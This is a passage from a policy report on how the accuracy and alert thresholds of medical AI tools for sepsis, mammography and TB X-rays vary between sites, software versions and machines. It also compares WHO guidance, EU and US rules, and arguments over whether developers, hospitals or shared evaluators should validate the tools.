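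The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 research letter that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUC for each hospital, obtained from the letter's research team. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with 0.72 at the two hospitals with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8% of encounters) and 0.54 and 0.56 at the two with the most (about 12%). The five hospitals in between show no clear pattern, with 0.60 where 6.5% of patients had sepsis and 0.70 where 8.2% did.

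Prevalence cannot lower an AUC by itself, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions, according to the letter. Old lung scars cause a similar problem in TB screening. The hospital with an AUC of 0.54 needed a different model or none, because neither the odds formula for prevalence nor a new threshold would have helped.

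### A version fitted to each hospital

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the first Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic replaced its billing-code definition with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of organ failure in a patient with a suspected infection. It also changed the type of model and let each customer fit the new model to its own past patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for the fitting.

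Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had fitted it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity there | PPV there | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
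|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. All four systems kept the old model running in the background, and its AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. But no site ran the new model without local fitting, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the local data and how much from the new method or definition.

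Fitting the model locally did not produce a common threshold. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. This makes sense because each system now has, in effect, its own model, but a hospital that has done the harder work of fitting the model still has to set its own threshold.

The last column describes a failure unrelated to the threshold. During the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable for patients without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, and Epic advises users to ignore them. In Michigan, 30% of people with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score. A threshold that catches 60% of the others therefore catches only 42% of all cases. At Emory, where 10% had no usable score, the same calculation gives 54%. Faster blood tests would help these patients, though many were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to act without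 an alert.

Even at a single hospital, a model's measured performance depends on whether the evaluator scores patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies that judge each patient only once, for instance by the highest score of the stay. When Wong and colleagues instead treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction about the rest of the stay, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 in Michigan and from 0.90 to 0.76 at Emory. The higher figure suits a hospital that puts a patient on a watch list once, while the lower one suits a hospital that pages a nurse at every alert, where staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

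Not every sepsis model varies this much. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University's hospitals use, at four sites of a community health system in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, which is evidence against the view that every hospital needs its own model. However, the AUC doesn't show whether one threshold would have worked at all four sites.

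### Mammograms and the machines that take them

Breast screening is a cleaner test of thresholds because the software analyzes only images, as in TB screening. The main worry is the recall rate, the share of women the service calls back for further tests.

In north-east Scotland, researchers ran Mia, a product of the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 stored screens from 2016 to 2019. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 48% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5%. Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the model of machine used there, though it had trained Mia on images from several makes, including an older model from the same manufacturer.

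The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the company worked out a new threshold. This lowered the recall rate, but on four machines the monthly rate then jumped from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%, at a different date on each. The information stored with each image showed that the cause was a software upgrade, which the hospital had installed on one X-ray machine after another. Mia had not changed and the radiologists' accuracy had hardly moved, so neither they nor Kheiron had any reason to suspect a problem.

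Kheiron then set separate thresholds for images taken before the upgrade (0.27) and after it (0.43). On screens not used to set them, Mia recalled 13% of women and found 277 of 303 cancers. With the original threshold it had found 298, so it now missed 21 more cancers but avoided 16,033 recalls, or about 760 for each additional cancer missed. Most people would accept that trade, but the recall rate was still too high for Mia to work alone under the British standard of less than 9%. The first radiologist to read these images recalled only 5.4% of the women and found 261 cancers.

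If the upgrade had lowered scores instead, it would have been as hard to notice as a CAD4TB update that lowers scores, because women with missed cancers come back with symptoms only months or years later.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ProFound AI, made by the American company iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in one Swiss programme, which used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. A single threshold of 23, on a scale of 0 to 100, flagged 23.5% of the images from the Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. The best thresholds by the Youden index were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using these thresholds reduced the share of images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the software found 101 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found, up from 99.

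The software still performed poorly on the Philips images. Radiologists had found 33 cancers on them, while the software found 21 with the common threshold and 25 with the machine's own threshold. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. They suspect that iCAD trained the software on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

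Their figures make the case less clear than that. Median scores were lower on the Philips machine than on the Siemens machine, both for images in general (3 against 10) and for cancers (28 against 75). When scores fall for both groups, a lower threshold corrects most of the problem. The threshold chosen with the Youden index flagged only 8.4% of Philips images, compared with 17.2% of GE images, and a lower one would have found more cancers. The index maximises the average of sensitivity and specificity, which was 85% for Philips and 87% to 88% for the other two. The Philips machine had 35 cancers, counting two that appeared within a year of a clear screen, which is too few to tell reliably whether the model was poor or the threshold too strict. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which inflates the results for all three machines.

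Separate thresholds also make scores harder to interpret, because each radiologist in this programme reads images from all three makes of machine. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but falls below the threshold on the Siemens machine, so anyone who relies on the score without checking which machine produced the image will make mistakes.

### When a new threshold is enough

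A hospital with scores and outcomes for its own patients can usually tell whether the problem is the threshold or the model. If the local AUC is high but the alert or recall rate is badly off, as in Scotland, the problem is the threshold. An AUC near 0.5, as at two of the nine sepsis hospitals, means the model itself is failing.

Another Epic product, an index of a person's risk of dying within a year, shows how easily an evaluator can mistake a poorly chosen threshold for a poor model. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that used a threshold of 45. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with advanced cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 and over in the south-eastern United States. The low sensitivity makes the index look worse in the second group, but its AUC there was higher (0.82 against 0.73). Lowering the threshold to 15 in the same older people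 gave 57% sensitivity and 88% specificity, which would be preferable if the additional cases found were worth the extra false alarms.

### What live use reveals, and what it hides

Google's mammography AI went through tests on both stored and new mammograms in the British health service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was about one percentage point lower. The developers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The scores had shifted in a way the first test had not revealed, and the threshold needed resetting.

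The live run could not have replaced the archive, though. At the cancer rate in the stored images, 9,266 women would have about 160 cancers, including those the first radiologist missed, and some of the missed ones take years to appear. A live run reveals a shift early because detecting one requires only the scores. A service can count how many people pass the threshold each week and investigate when the number jumps. It needs outcomes to find out whether the patients, the machines or the software changed.

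Using a model in live care can also change the outcomes it is judged against. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient then counts as a success for the model. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common than before the new version arrived. This is reassuring, but the old version had already been raising alerts. Records from before a hospital had any such software avoid this problem. Neither kind of data includes people with sepsis whom nobody treated, just as TB programmes have no test results for people they left untested because of low scores.

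In silent running, the software scores real patients but staff don't see the results. This avoids most of the contamination and still reveals problems caused by late blood tests and upgraded machines. Patel and colleagues regard it as the minimum before a hospital starts using a model. It is much harder to arrange once the model is in use. The four health systems could not silently test the two versions side by side because their staff already depended on the alerts.

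### Which hospitals check

Epic lets each customer choose the alert threshold for its sepsis model. After a study found the alerts slow, an Epic spokesperson said that most customers use a threshold several points lower than the study's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. That may well be true, but a developer whose customers choose the threshold can answer any bad result by pointing to a different one. A hospital that wants to know whether the model itself is any good should therefore ask for the AUC as well.

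Many hospitals don't measure either. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients, citing a 2025 study of how American hospitals use and evaluate predictive models. The slow replacement of the old sepsis model also suggests this. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The organisations that had switched ran almost eight hospitals each on average, which suggests that big groups found switching easier, though there is no matching figure for those still using the old version.

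The amount of data required would explain some of the delay. A hospital with 5,000 adult admissions and emergency visits a year would need seven years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for fitting the model. Measuring sensitivity takes less data. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within five points takes 369 cases of sepsis by the formula in WHO's TB toolkit. That is about 11,000 encounters if 3.3% of patients have sepsis, as in the four health systems together, and the hospital could collect them in a little over two years. It would not have to pay for laboratory tests, as a TB programme does, because the outcomes are already in its records, but it may lack a person who can extract and analyse them.

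Breast-screening services face a similar limit. Kheiron used 200 cancers to reset the Scottish threshold, and a service that finds eight cancers per thousand women would have to screen 25,000 women to find that many. The Scottish researchers expect many centres to lack either the data or the expertise to reset a threshold themselves.

Patel and colleagues found 22 studies that tested Epic's predictive models on outside patients, and most of the lead authors work at universities or large teaching hospitals. Those hospitals tend to have the sickest patients, on whom both versions of Epic's sepsis model did worst. A community hospital that has never tested the model may therefore be getting better predictions than the published figures suggest. But it would not know whether its threshold was right, and borrowing one from a teaching hospital could easily give worse results.

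## What guidelines, laws and manufacturers assign to whom

Many hospitals and TB programmes use software without checking whether its threshold suits their patients, and most places have no rule against this. WHO expects programmes to check but cannot compel them. Medical device laws deal mainly with the manufacturer. A few European and American rules also apply to the organisation using the software, but they require careful operation more than measurement of accuracy.

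### WHO's 2021 recommendation

WHO's recommendation on CAD is conditional, which leaves each country to judge whether it fits local circumstances. WHO also rates the certainty of the evidence as low. A ministry that adopts CAD is therefore making its own decision and cannot treat the guideline as approval of a particular product or threshold.

In the evaluations behind the recommendation, sensitivity and specificity differed widely between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold. WHO therefore calls it essential to set the threshold for each product, in each setting and population, so that the programme gets the accuracy and the number of laboratory tests it expects. This gives the deployer the most clearly assigned evaluation job in the field. WHO followed up with the toolkit for local studies.

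It is less clear who should evaluate products that WHO's guideline group did not review. WHO says its recommendation covers any brand that "upon external validation" performs no worse than the three products from 2020. The guideline does not specify who should do the validation or on which images. A developer could commission a study, find its product no worse, and tell buyers that the recommendation applied. Newer versions of the three original products raise the same question.

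### Six products, tested on images that developers cannot see

WHO filled part of this gap in 2024 with an open call for developers to submit their software. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit in Geneva, tested the submissions, and a WHO advisory group judged the results in January 2025. Six products met the standard, according to the announcement that EATG reposted.

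*FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025) describes FIND's collection of almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions. Germany's research ministry paid for the collection. The images come from studies with published results, but developers never receive them, and FIND runs the software on its own secure platform. WHO asked for this arrangement in 2021, and few ministries could build anything like it alone.

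The evaluator, FIND, was not completely separate from the body that signed off. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), the policy statement that contains FIND's report, lists a FIND employee as a member of the advisory group. FIND has no competing product, so its presence is much less worrying than a developer's would be.

Approval also does not settle which threshold to use. Chen and colleagues point out that neither the 2021 guideline nor the 2025 statement sets a universal threshold. A product can pass because its scores separate people with TB well from people without it, even if its developer recommends a poor threshold.

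One round of testing also does not cover later versions. Nguyen and colleagues write that independent testing does not replace local checks, and that programmes need explicit version control and a new check after each substantive update. They do not say who should do this check. FIND could rerun its archive quickly if a developer submitted the update, but nothing requires the developer to submit it before releasing it.

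### What WHO wants developers to prove

In prequalification, a separate WHO process, WHO examines a single product's evidence and the company's quality controls. UN agencies and many governments rely on the resulting list when they buy. In September 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was widening the programme to include innovative TB screening technologies. These presumably include CAD, for which WHO (2024) had already drafted a technical specification.

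The draft assigns most of the work to the developer. The developer has to validate the software on images it did not use in training, separately for screening and triage, with data from at least two WHO regions. It also has to compare the software with a panel of at least three radiologists, report every relevant study, and identify those it ran itself. WHO audits companies after listing and removes products that no longer comply.

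The recommended sample sizes are much larger than those for a local threshold study:

| Study design | People | People with TB among them |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control | 760 with TB and over 1,500 without | 760 |
| Triage, 10% with TB | over 3,100 | about 310 |
| Screening, 2% with TB | over 15,350 | about 307 |
| For comparison: a programme's own threshold study at 2%, under the toolkit | 6,900 | 138 |

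The developer's studies are larger because they have to show that the software is no worse than a human reader, which takes more data than estimating a sensitivity to within five points. They still include too few people for precise estimates in subgroups. The draft calls for enough cases to characterise accuracy by age, sex, HIV status, earlier TB, smoking, obesity and other factors. If a quarter of the 307 people with TB in a screening study also had HIV, an estimated sensitivity of 90% among those 77 people could be off by almost seven points either way.

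The developer must state its recommended threshold, the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, and whether it recommends different thresholds for different groups, populations or countries. However, a developer can comply by declaring a single threshold for everybody, without showing that the threshold works in any particular country.

Updates are treated similarly. The developer needs a marketing certificate for the exact version it submits. If some of its evidence comes from an earlier version, it has to justify in writing why the changes do not invalidate that evidence. That justification could be correct about accuracy and still leave programmes with the wrong threshold, as with the move from version 6 to version 7 of CAD4TB. The draft does ask for instructions on continued safe use after a version change, which would be the natural place to warn users about this.

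WHO prequalification does not assess whether CAD improves care in a given population when combined with the health service's other work. The draft assigns that evaluation to programme managers and health ministries. It also excludes from prequalification software that only assists a trained reader, so a country that keeps radiologists in charge may find that WHO has not prequalified the kind of product it wants.

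### Thailand's tests on Thai images

The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand tests products as a third party between developers and the programme, using 1,012 X-rays from five institutions around the country. Three radiologists read each image independently, and the majority decides whether it shows TB. The state-backed Thailand Centre of Excellence for Life Sciences funded the project.

The health ministry's TB division, a deployer, asked the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand to test CAD4TB. In the college's *Test Report CAD4TB Version 7* (2025), at the threshold of 60 that Delft Imaging recommends, the software flagged 494 of the 585 X-rays that showed TB and 18 of the 427 that did not. At 46, the threshold with the highest Youden index on these images, it flagged 550 of the 585 and 38 of the 427.

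The Thai company Cariva submitted its product to the same test. At the company's recommended threshold of 0.229, the product flagged 556 of the 585, with 39 false alarms, according to the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Test Report MOPH AI CXR Version 1* (2026).

| | CAD4TB at 60 (recommended) | CAD4TB at 46 | MOPH AI CXR at 0.229 (recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
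| Sensitivity | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| Specificity | 96% | 91% | 91% |

The two products separate the images about equally well and perform almost identically at suitable thresholds, so nearly all of the difference between their miss rates of 16% and 5% comes from the default thresholds. WHO's 2025 accuracy targets for screening tests include a minimum of 90% sensitivity with 80% specificity. CAD4TB meets this minimum on these images at any threshold from 28 to 53, but Delft's default is 60. Cariva's default is well within the corresponding range for its product, 0.08 to 0.46.

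A threshold of 60 could still be right elsewhere. Suppose 1% of the people in a screening programme have TB and the accuracy is the same as in the Thai test. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 46 would then find about 10 more cases per 10,000 people and add about 460 needless tests, or 48 per additional case. A programme willing to do 50 tests per additional case would be close to its limit. The college suggests a threshold of 40 to 50 for community screening, which seems reasonable on these figures, and warns that a threshold chosen on its images needs local calibration before clinical use.

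There are good reasons for the warning. The reference standard is the radiologists' opinion, with no sputum test, so a person with TB and a normal-looking X-ray counts as healthy. Radiologists miss some laboratory-confirmed cases, so the software's true sensitivity in a Thai community could be well below the college's figures. The college also left out people with HIV, a group in which other countries have found some of the worst results. In addition, 58% of the images show TB. The report gives a positive predictive value of 94% at a threshold of 46, but at a prevalence of 1% it would be about 10%.

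The Thai approach is still well worth it for programmes. The college can test any new product or version on the same images, and it publishes sensitivity and specificity at a hundred thresholds, so each programme can look up the effect of the threshold it chooses. A small drawback is that a developer could use the published tables to pick its next default threshold, which would then look better on the college's images than it would elsewhere.

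### What developers recommend

Developers give inconsistent guidance on who should choose the threshold. Delft lets users set CAD4TB's threshold and will analyse some buyers' X-rays for them, but it recommends a standard threshold of 60. Some evaluators took the default to be 50, so a programme that adopts "the manufacturer's threshold" from a published study may not be using the current one. Cariva recommends one threshold for all uses and gives it to three significant figures, which suggests more precision than 1,012 images can support. Qure.ai also has a single default for qXR.

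A default threshold is useful when a programme starts, and without one small programmes would have nothing to start from. But it blurs responsibility for missed cases, because the developer can say that users should have set their own threshold and the programme can say that it followed the recommendation. It would help if developers published the evidence behind each default, including the country, patient type, software version and target sensitivity. WHO's draft specification would require companies that apply for prequalification to provide most of this.

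### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives separate duties to deployers and "providers". A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. Most software that helps diagnose disease needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check medical devices. This requirement makes the software "high-risk" under the Act.

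Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against accuracy measures fixed in advance. Its data must take account of the geographical and practical setting where the system is meant to be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions, including for specific groups where appropriate, and monitor the product after sale. A notified body checks the evidence. A developer that sold one threshold for Europe without looking at differences between countries would have difficulty showing that it complied, although the Act sets no number for how much variation is too much.

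The deployer's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor its operation and report serious problems. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. None of these duties requires it to measure sensitivity. A hospital must set its own threshold only if the developer's instructions require it, so in practice the developer decides how much evaluation the hospital has to do. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but not for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

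A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. A substantial modification is one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Moving a threshold within a range that the developer's instructions allow should not count. Retraining the model on local X-rays probably would, unless the developer had planned for it. Using software meant for adults on ten-year-olds might also count, since it changes the purpose. Existing device law has a similar rule for anyone who changes a device's purpose or alters it in a way that may affect compliance. A cautious hospital lawyer could conclude that keeping the default threshold is safest, even though WHO wants thresholds to be set locally.

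The Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone who makes or uses medical AI. Under the 2024 text, they begin to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply to them only through device legislation.

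The Act places no duties on a deployer in Lesotho or the Philippines, but people screened outside Europe still get some benefit from European checks on developers. WHO's 2020 review covered the three products that had a CE mark, the European sign of conformity, and the draft prequalification specification accepts European certificates as evidence of regulatory approval.

### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and regulates the companies that make them, but it has little authority over how hospitals use authorised products. Under its guidance on planned changes, finalised in December 2024, a developer can submit a plan with its product that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include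 changes for all users or adaptations to a single site, so a developer could in principle get advance approval to reset the threshold at each hospital. WHO's draft specification recommends that CAD developers consider an earlier version of this guidance.

In another draft, from January 2025, the FDA asks developers to think about monitoring a product over its whole life, including how they would detect a fall in accuracy after sale. Both documents are non-binding guidance, though companies usually follow it.

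American rules on electronic records require more disclosure to hospitals. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified records systems have had to show users information about each predictive tool they supply, such as its training data, the results of outside validation and, where available, its validity on local data. A hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model should benefit directly. But in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements. Without them, a hospital would have to negotiate for the same information in its contract, and large hospital groups have much more bargaining power than small ones.

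Deployers' most direct duty concerns discrimination. Since May 2025, health providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A model that reads only an X-ray does not take sex or age as a listed input, even if it misses more cases among women, so it is unclear whether providers must identify it, though the general ban on discrimination still applies. A hospital that set separate thresholds for women and men to correct the gap would be openly using sex as an input, which could attract more legal scrutiny than the gap itself.

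The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance in September 2025 that comes closest to WHO's position. They recommend that hospitals ask vendors how a tool was tested and whether the test patients were similar to their own, then monitor the tool in use, with more effort for riskier tools. They also recommend that hospitals report AI safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can keep its accreditation without following it.

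### Who has each job, and which jobs have no owner

The table matches these documents to the tasks a TB programme needs done. It includes European and American rules where they apply, although most people screened for TB with CAD live in places those rules don't cover.

| Job | Who has it | Under which document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the scores separate people with and without TB | Developer, and FIND for products in WHO's 2024 call | WHO's draft specification; WHO's 2025 statement; device law | A duty to submit new versions to FIND |
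| Recommending a default threshold | Developer | WHO's draft specification | Proof that it suits a given country |
| Setting the local threshold | Programme | WHO's 2021 guideline | Funding, and any consequence for not doing it |
| Measuring accuracy in patient groups | Developer | WHO's draft specification; EU AI Act, from August 2027 at the earliest | Anyone obliged to measure it locally |
| Testing an update | Developer | WHO's draft specification; FDA guidance | Anyone obliged to reset thresholds already in use |
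| Monitoring the software in use | Developer and deployer | EU AI Act, not yet in force for devices; Joint Commission guidance, voluntary | A binding duty in most countries with a lot of TB |
| Showing that screening with CAD improves care | Programme managers and ministries | WHO's draft specification | A deadline or a required study |
| Testing some people with low scores after the start, to count missed cases | Nobody | None | The whole job |
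| Signing off that the local threshold is good enough to start or continue | Nobody | None | The whole job |

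## Arguments for developers, deployers and shared evaluators

Hospitals, manufacturers and researchers disagree about who should take on the jobs that nobody is responsible for, and most of them have a stake in the answer. Suppose a programme uses version 6 of CAD4TB on a remote server with a threshold of 52, and one night the developer replaces it with version 7 while the threshold stays the same. In the southern African data on these two versions, that change raises the share of missed cases from 10% to more than 25%. If the programme screens 10,000 people a year and 1% have TB, it will miss more than 25 of those 100 people instead of 10, and the laboratory will have no reason to report a problem. The arguments can be compared by asking who could know about the change, who could check its effect and who would pay.

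### Repeated validation by the deployer

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for local evaluation in a two-page letter titled *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from outside the data its developer used, often on just one or a few datasets that happened to be available. Youssef and colleagues think a good result on those datasets is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital. They propose that each site test the model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The site would start with its own past records, then run the model silently on current patients. It could then fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.

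Part of their argument concerns models that use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. This point applies less to TB software, which reads only the X-ray, but patients and X-ray machines still differ from place to place.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, add that a model can go wrong at a place where it used to work. One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. At the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. A surgeon who looked only at the AUC would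 have missed this problem, and a surgeon who used a fixed cut-off, say a 5% risk, would have turned away or worried more and more patients even as their actual risk fell.

Youssef and colleagues want to replace outside tests, whereas Van Calster and colleagues want many more of them, in many places, to measure how much a model's accuracy varies. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study, because good results at tens of sites don't guarantee good results at the next one. Their position is easier to defend. If each site tests only for itself, each has to discover the same fault separately. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before one outside study made its weakness widely known. A small site can also use results from elsewhere to decide how much local testing it needs. A model that has performed almost identically at 30 sites needs a smaller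 check at the next one than a model whose performance has ranged from excellent to useless.

The main objection to requiring local validation is the burden it places on deployers. In a review of AI reading of chest X-rays for TB, Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023) warn that threshold studies place a high burden on programmes and that their results are prone to error. Much richer organisations have the same complaint. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that rural hospitals and those serving poor patients may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of them have not adopted it. A strict duty to validate locally could therefore keep the software out of the places with the fewest radiologists.

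Some local checks take few resources, though. Youssef and colleagues think even a small amount of data from a short period is valuable, and Carnimeo and colleagues describe a Manila team that set a usable threshold from its routine records.

Judging by the specificity in the southern African data, a van that screens 400 people a week at a threshold of 52 would refer about 180 of them with version 6, but fewer than 140 after the overnight update to version 7. With version 6, chance alone would rarely take the weekly total below 160, so a manager could notice the drop within a week or two simply by counting referrals. But the manager might think that the van had moved to a healthier neighbourhood.

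If the manager knows about the update, a better check is to run version 7 on the stored X-rays of people the programme has already diagnosed. The old scores are in its records, so it doesn't need version 6. Of every 90 cases that version 6 caught, at least 15, or one in six, would now fall below the threshold. In a file of 50 known cases, about eight would, and the programme can see this without a laboratory test. The file contains no cases that version 6 missed, so the programme can see which cases the update loses but not which it gains.

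The deployer could check the model for changes almost for free, if told to. Repeating the validation once a year would not be enough, because an update made the day after a check would go unnoticed for a year. The deployer also can't reverse an update on a server it doesn't own.

### Why hospitals point to the developer

In late 2025 the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices after they go on sale, and received more than 100 comments. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American College of Surgeons, for example, said vendors should do it, not surgeons.

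The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, says hospitals can't see inside the models and so have trouble finding their flaws. It wants the FDA to set standards for how to measure performance, what result should trigger a closer look, and what vendors have to tell users. Hospitals benefit if someone else does this work. The association also asked the FDA to exempt software whose advice a clinician independently reviews, which could cover some alerts much like the sepsis model that performed badly.

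There is still a good argument for evaluation by the developer. Only the developer knows which images it trained the model on, and it decides when to release a new version. It can also test once for all its customers, while a hundred customers would each have to repeat the same work. The developer also receives the money from sales. Nguyen and colleagues list the usual ways of paying for TB software as a fee for each image, a fee for each device, or a bundle with other equipment. But under any of these, the developer earns about the same whether a programme's threshold is right or wrong, so it has little financial reason to get it right. The feedback it receives is complaints, which come mainly from programmes with too many needless tests, so a company that responds to them would tend to set its default threshold too high.

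Two trade associations argue that existing quality rules already oblige manufacturers to collect feedback, handle complaints and improve their products, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, an article by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. The equipment maker Olympus says companies also study device logs. One of the associations, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, told the FDA that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may need no monitoring after sale.

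The evidence from screening counts against this reply. Complaints rarely reveal missed cases, and an unchanged model can still go wrong, as Kheiron's did after the X-ray upgrade in Scotland. The American Hospital Association notes that the FDA's reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death. A change in a model's score scale fits none of them well, because the software runs as designed and the harm is a missed diagnosis. The association suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is used on.

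A better argument, which manufacturers make but don't emphasize, is that a developer can't measure sensitivity in a hospital without that hospital's outcome data. Hospitals would have to extract and send the data, which is a large part of the work they hope to avoid.

The developer, however, is best placed to evaluate the overnight update. It knows about the change weeks ahead, has both versions, and can run them on the same archive before release. It could then tell users that a threshold of 52 on version 6 corresponds to about 21 on version 7. This conversion might hold reasonably well in other places, because the threshold in the KwaZulu-Natal comparison fell by a similar amount, though both datasets come from southern Africa.

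Even a perfect conversion table would not settle which threshold to use, because version 7 is also more accurate. At 90% sensitivity, its higher specificity would avoid around 990 needless tests per 10,000 people. The programme could instead lower the threshold further, do as many tests as before and find more cases. The developer can't tell which option the programme would prefer.

The conversion table would require very little from the developer, but resetting the threshold at each site takes the customer time and may require new tests. A programme that used Delft's one free analysis when it started would have none left for its first update.

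### A shared test set

Qin and colleagues ended their comparison of 12 products by calling for an impartial evaluation centre that could keep publishing new results as the software changes. By May 2024, 16 products were on the market. FIND's platform already does much of what such a centre would do.

The economic argument for a shared evaluation centre is that a hidden test set is a public good. One programme can use the results without leaving less for the others, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Most small deployers could not build a hidden test set themselves, and developers can't because it has to stay hidden from them.

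The Stop TB Partnership withholds the South African X-rays so that it can use them in future product evaluations. Other researchers can request the anonymised data but can't see the images, so they can't check, for instance, whether the picture quality is typical. They have to trust the evaluator, much as users otherwise have to trust the developer. The best remedy is probably a second body with its own hidden images, such as the Thai college of radiologists, because a product that did well on one set and badly on the other would prompt questions.

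A more serious problem is that a large archive can still leave out the people a programme screens. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) discusses former miners in southern Africa, many of whom have both TB and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from silica dust. Few studies have tested TB software on people exposed to silica. A product could do very well on a worldwide archive yet send most of these miners for needless tests. Adding miners to the archive would help them, but some other group will always be missing.

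Qin and colleagues' findings also complicate their proposal for a platform that helps programmes choose thresholds for their own circumstances. Thresholds from Bangladesh and Viet Nam failed on the South African images in their study. Qin and colleagues resolve this by calling on-site research crucial as well. The realistic role for a shared evaluator is to rule out weak products and show roughly where to start looking for a threshold.

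Countries may also hesitate to contribute X-rays. The 2023 review by Geric and colleagues raises the question of who controls health data when the data are worth money, and notes that companies in wealthy countries develop the software mainly for use in poorer ones. A ministry might reasonably ask what it would get in return for thousands of its citizens' X-rays. One answer would be each product's accuracy on that country's own images, which would be more useful to the ministry than the worldwide average.

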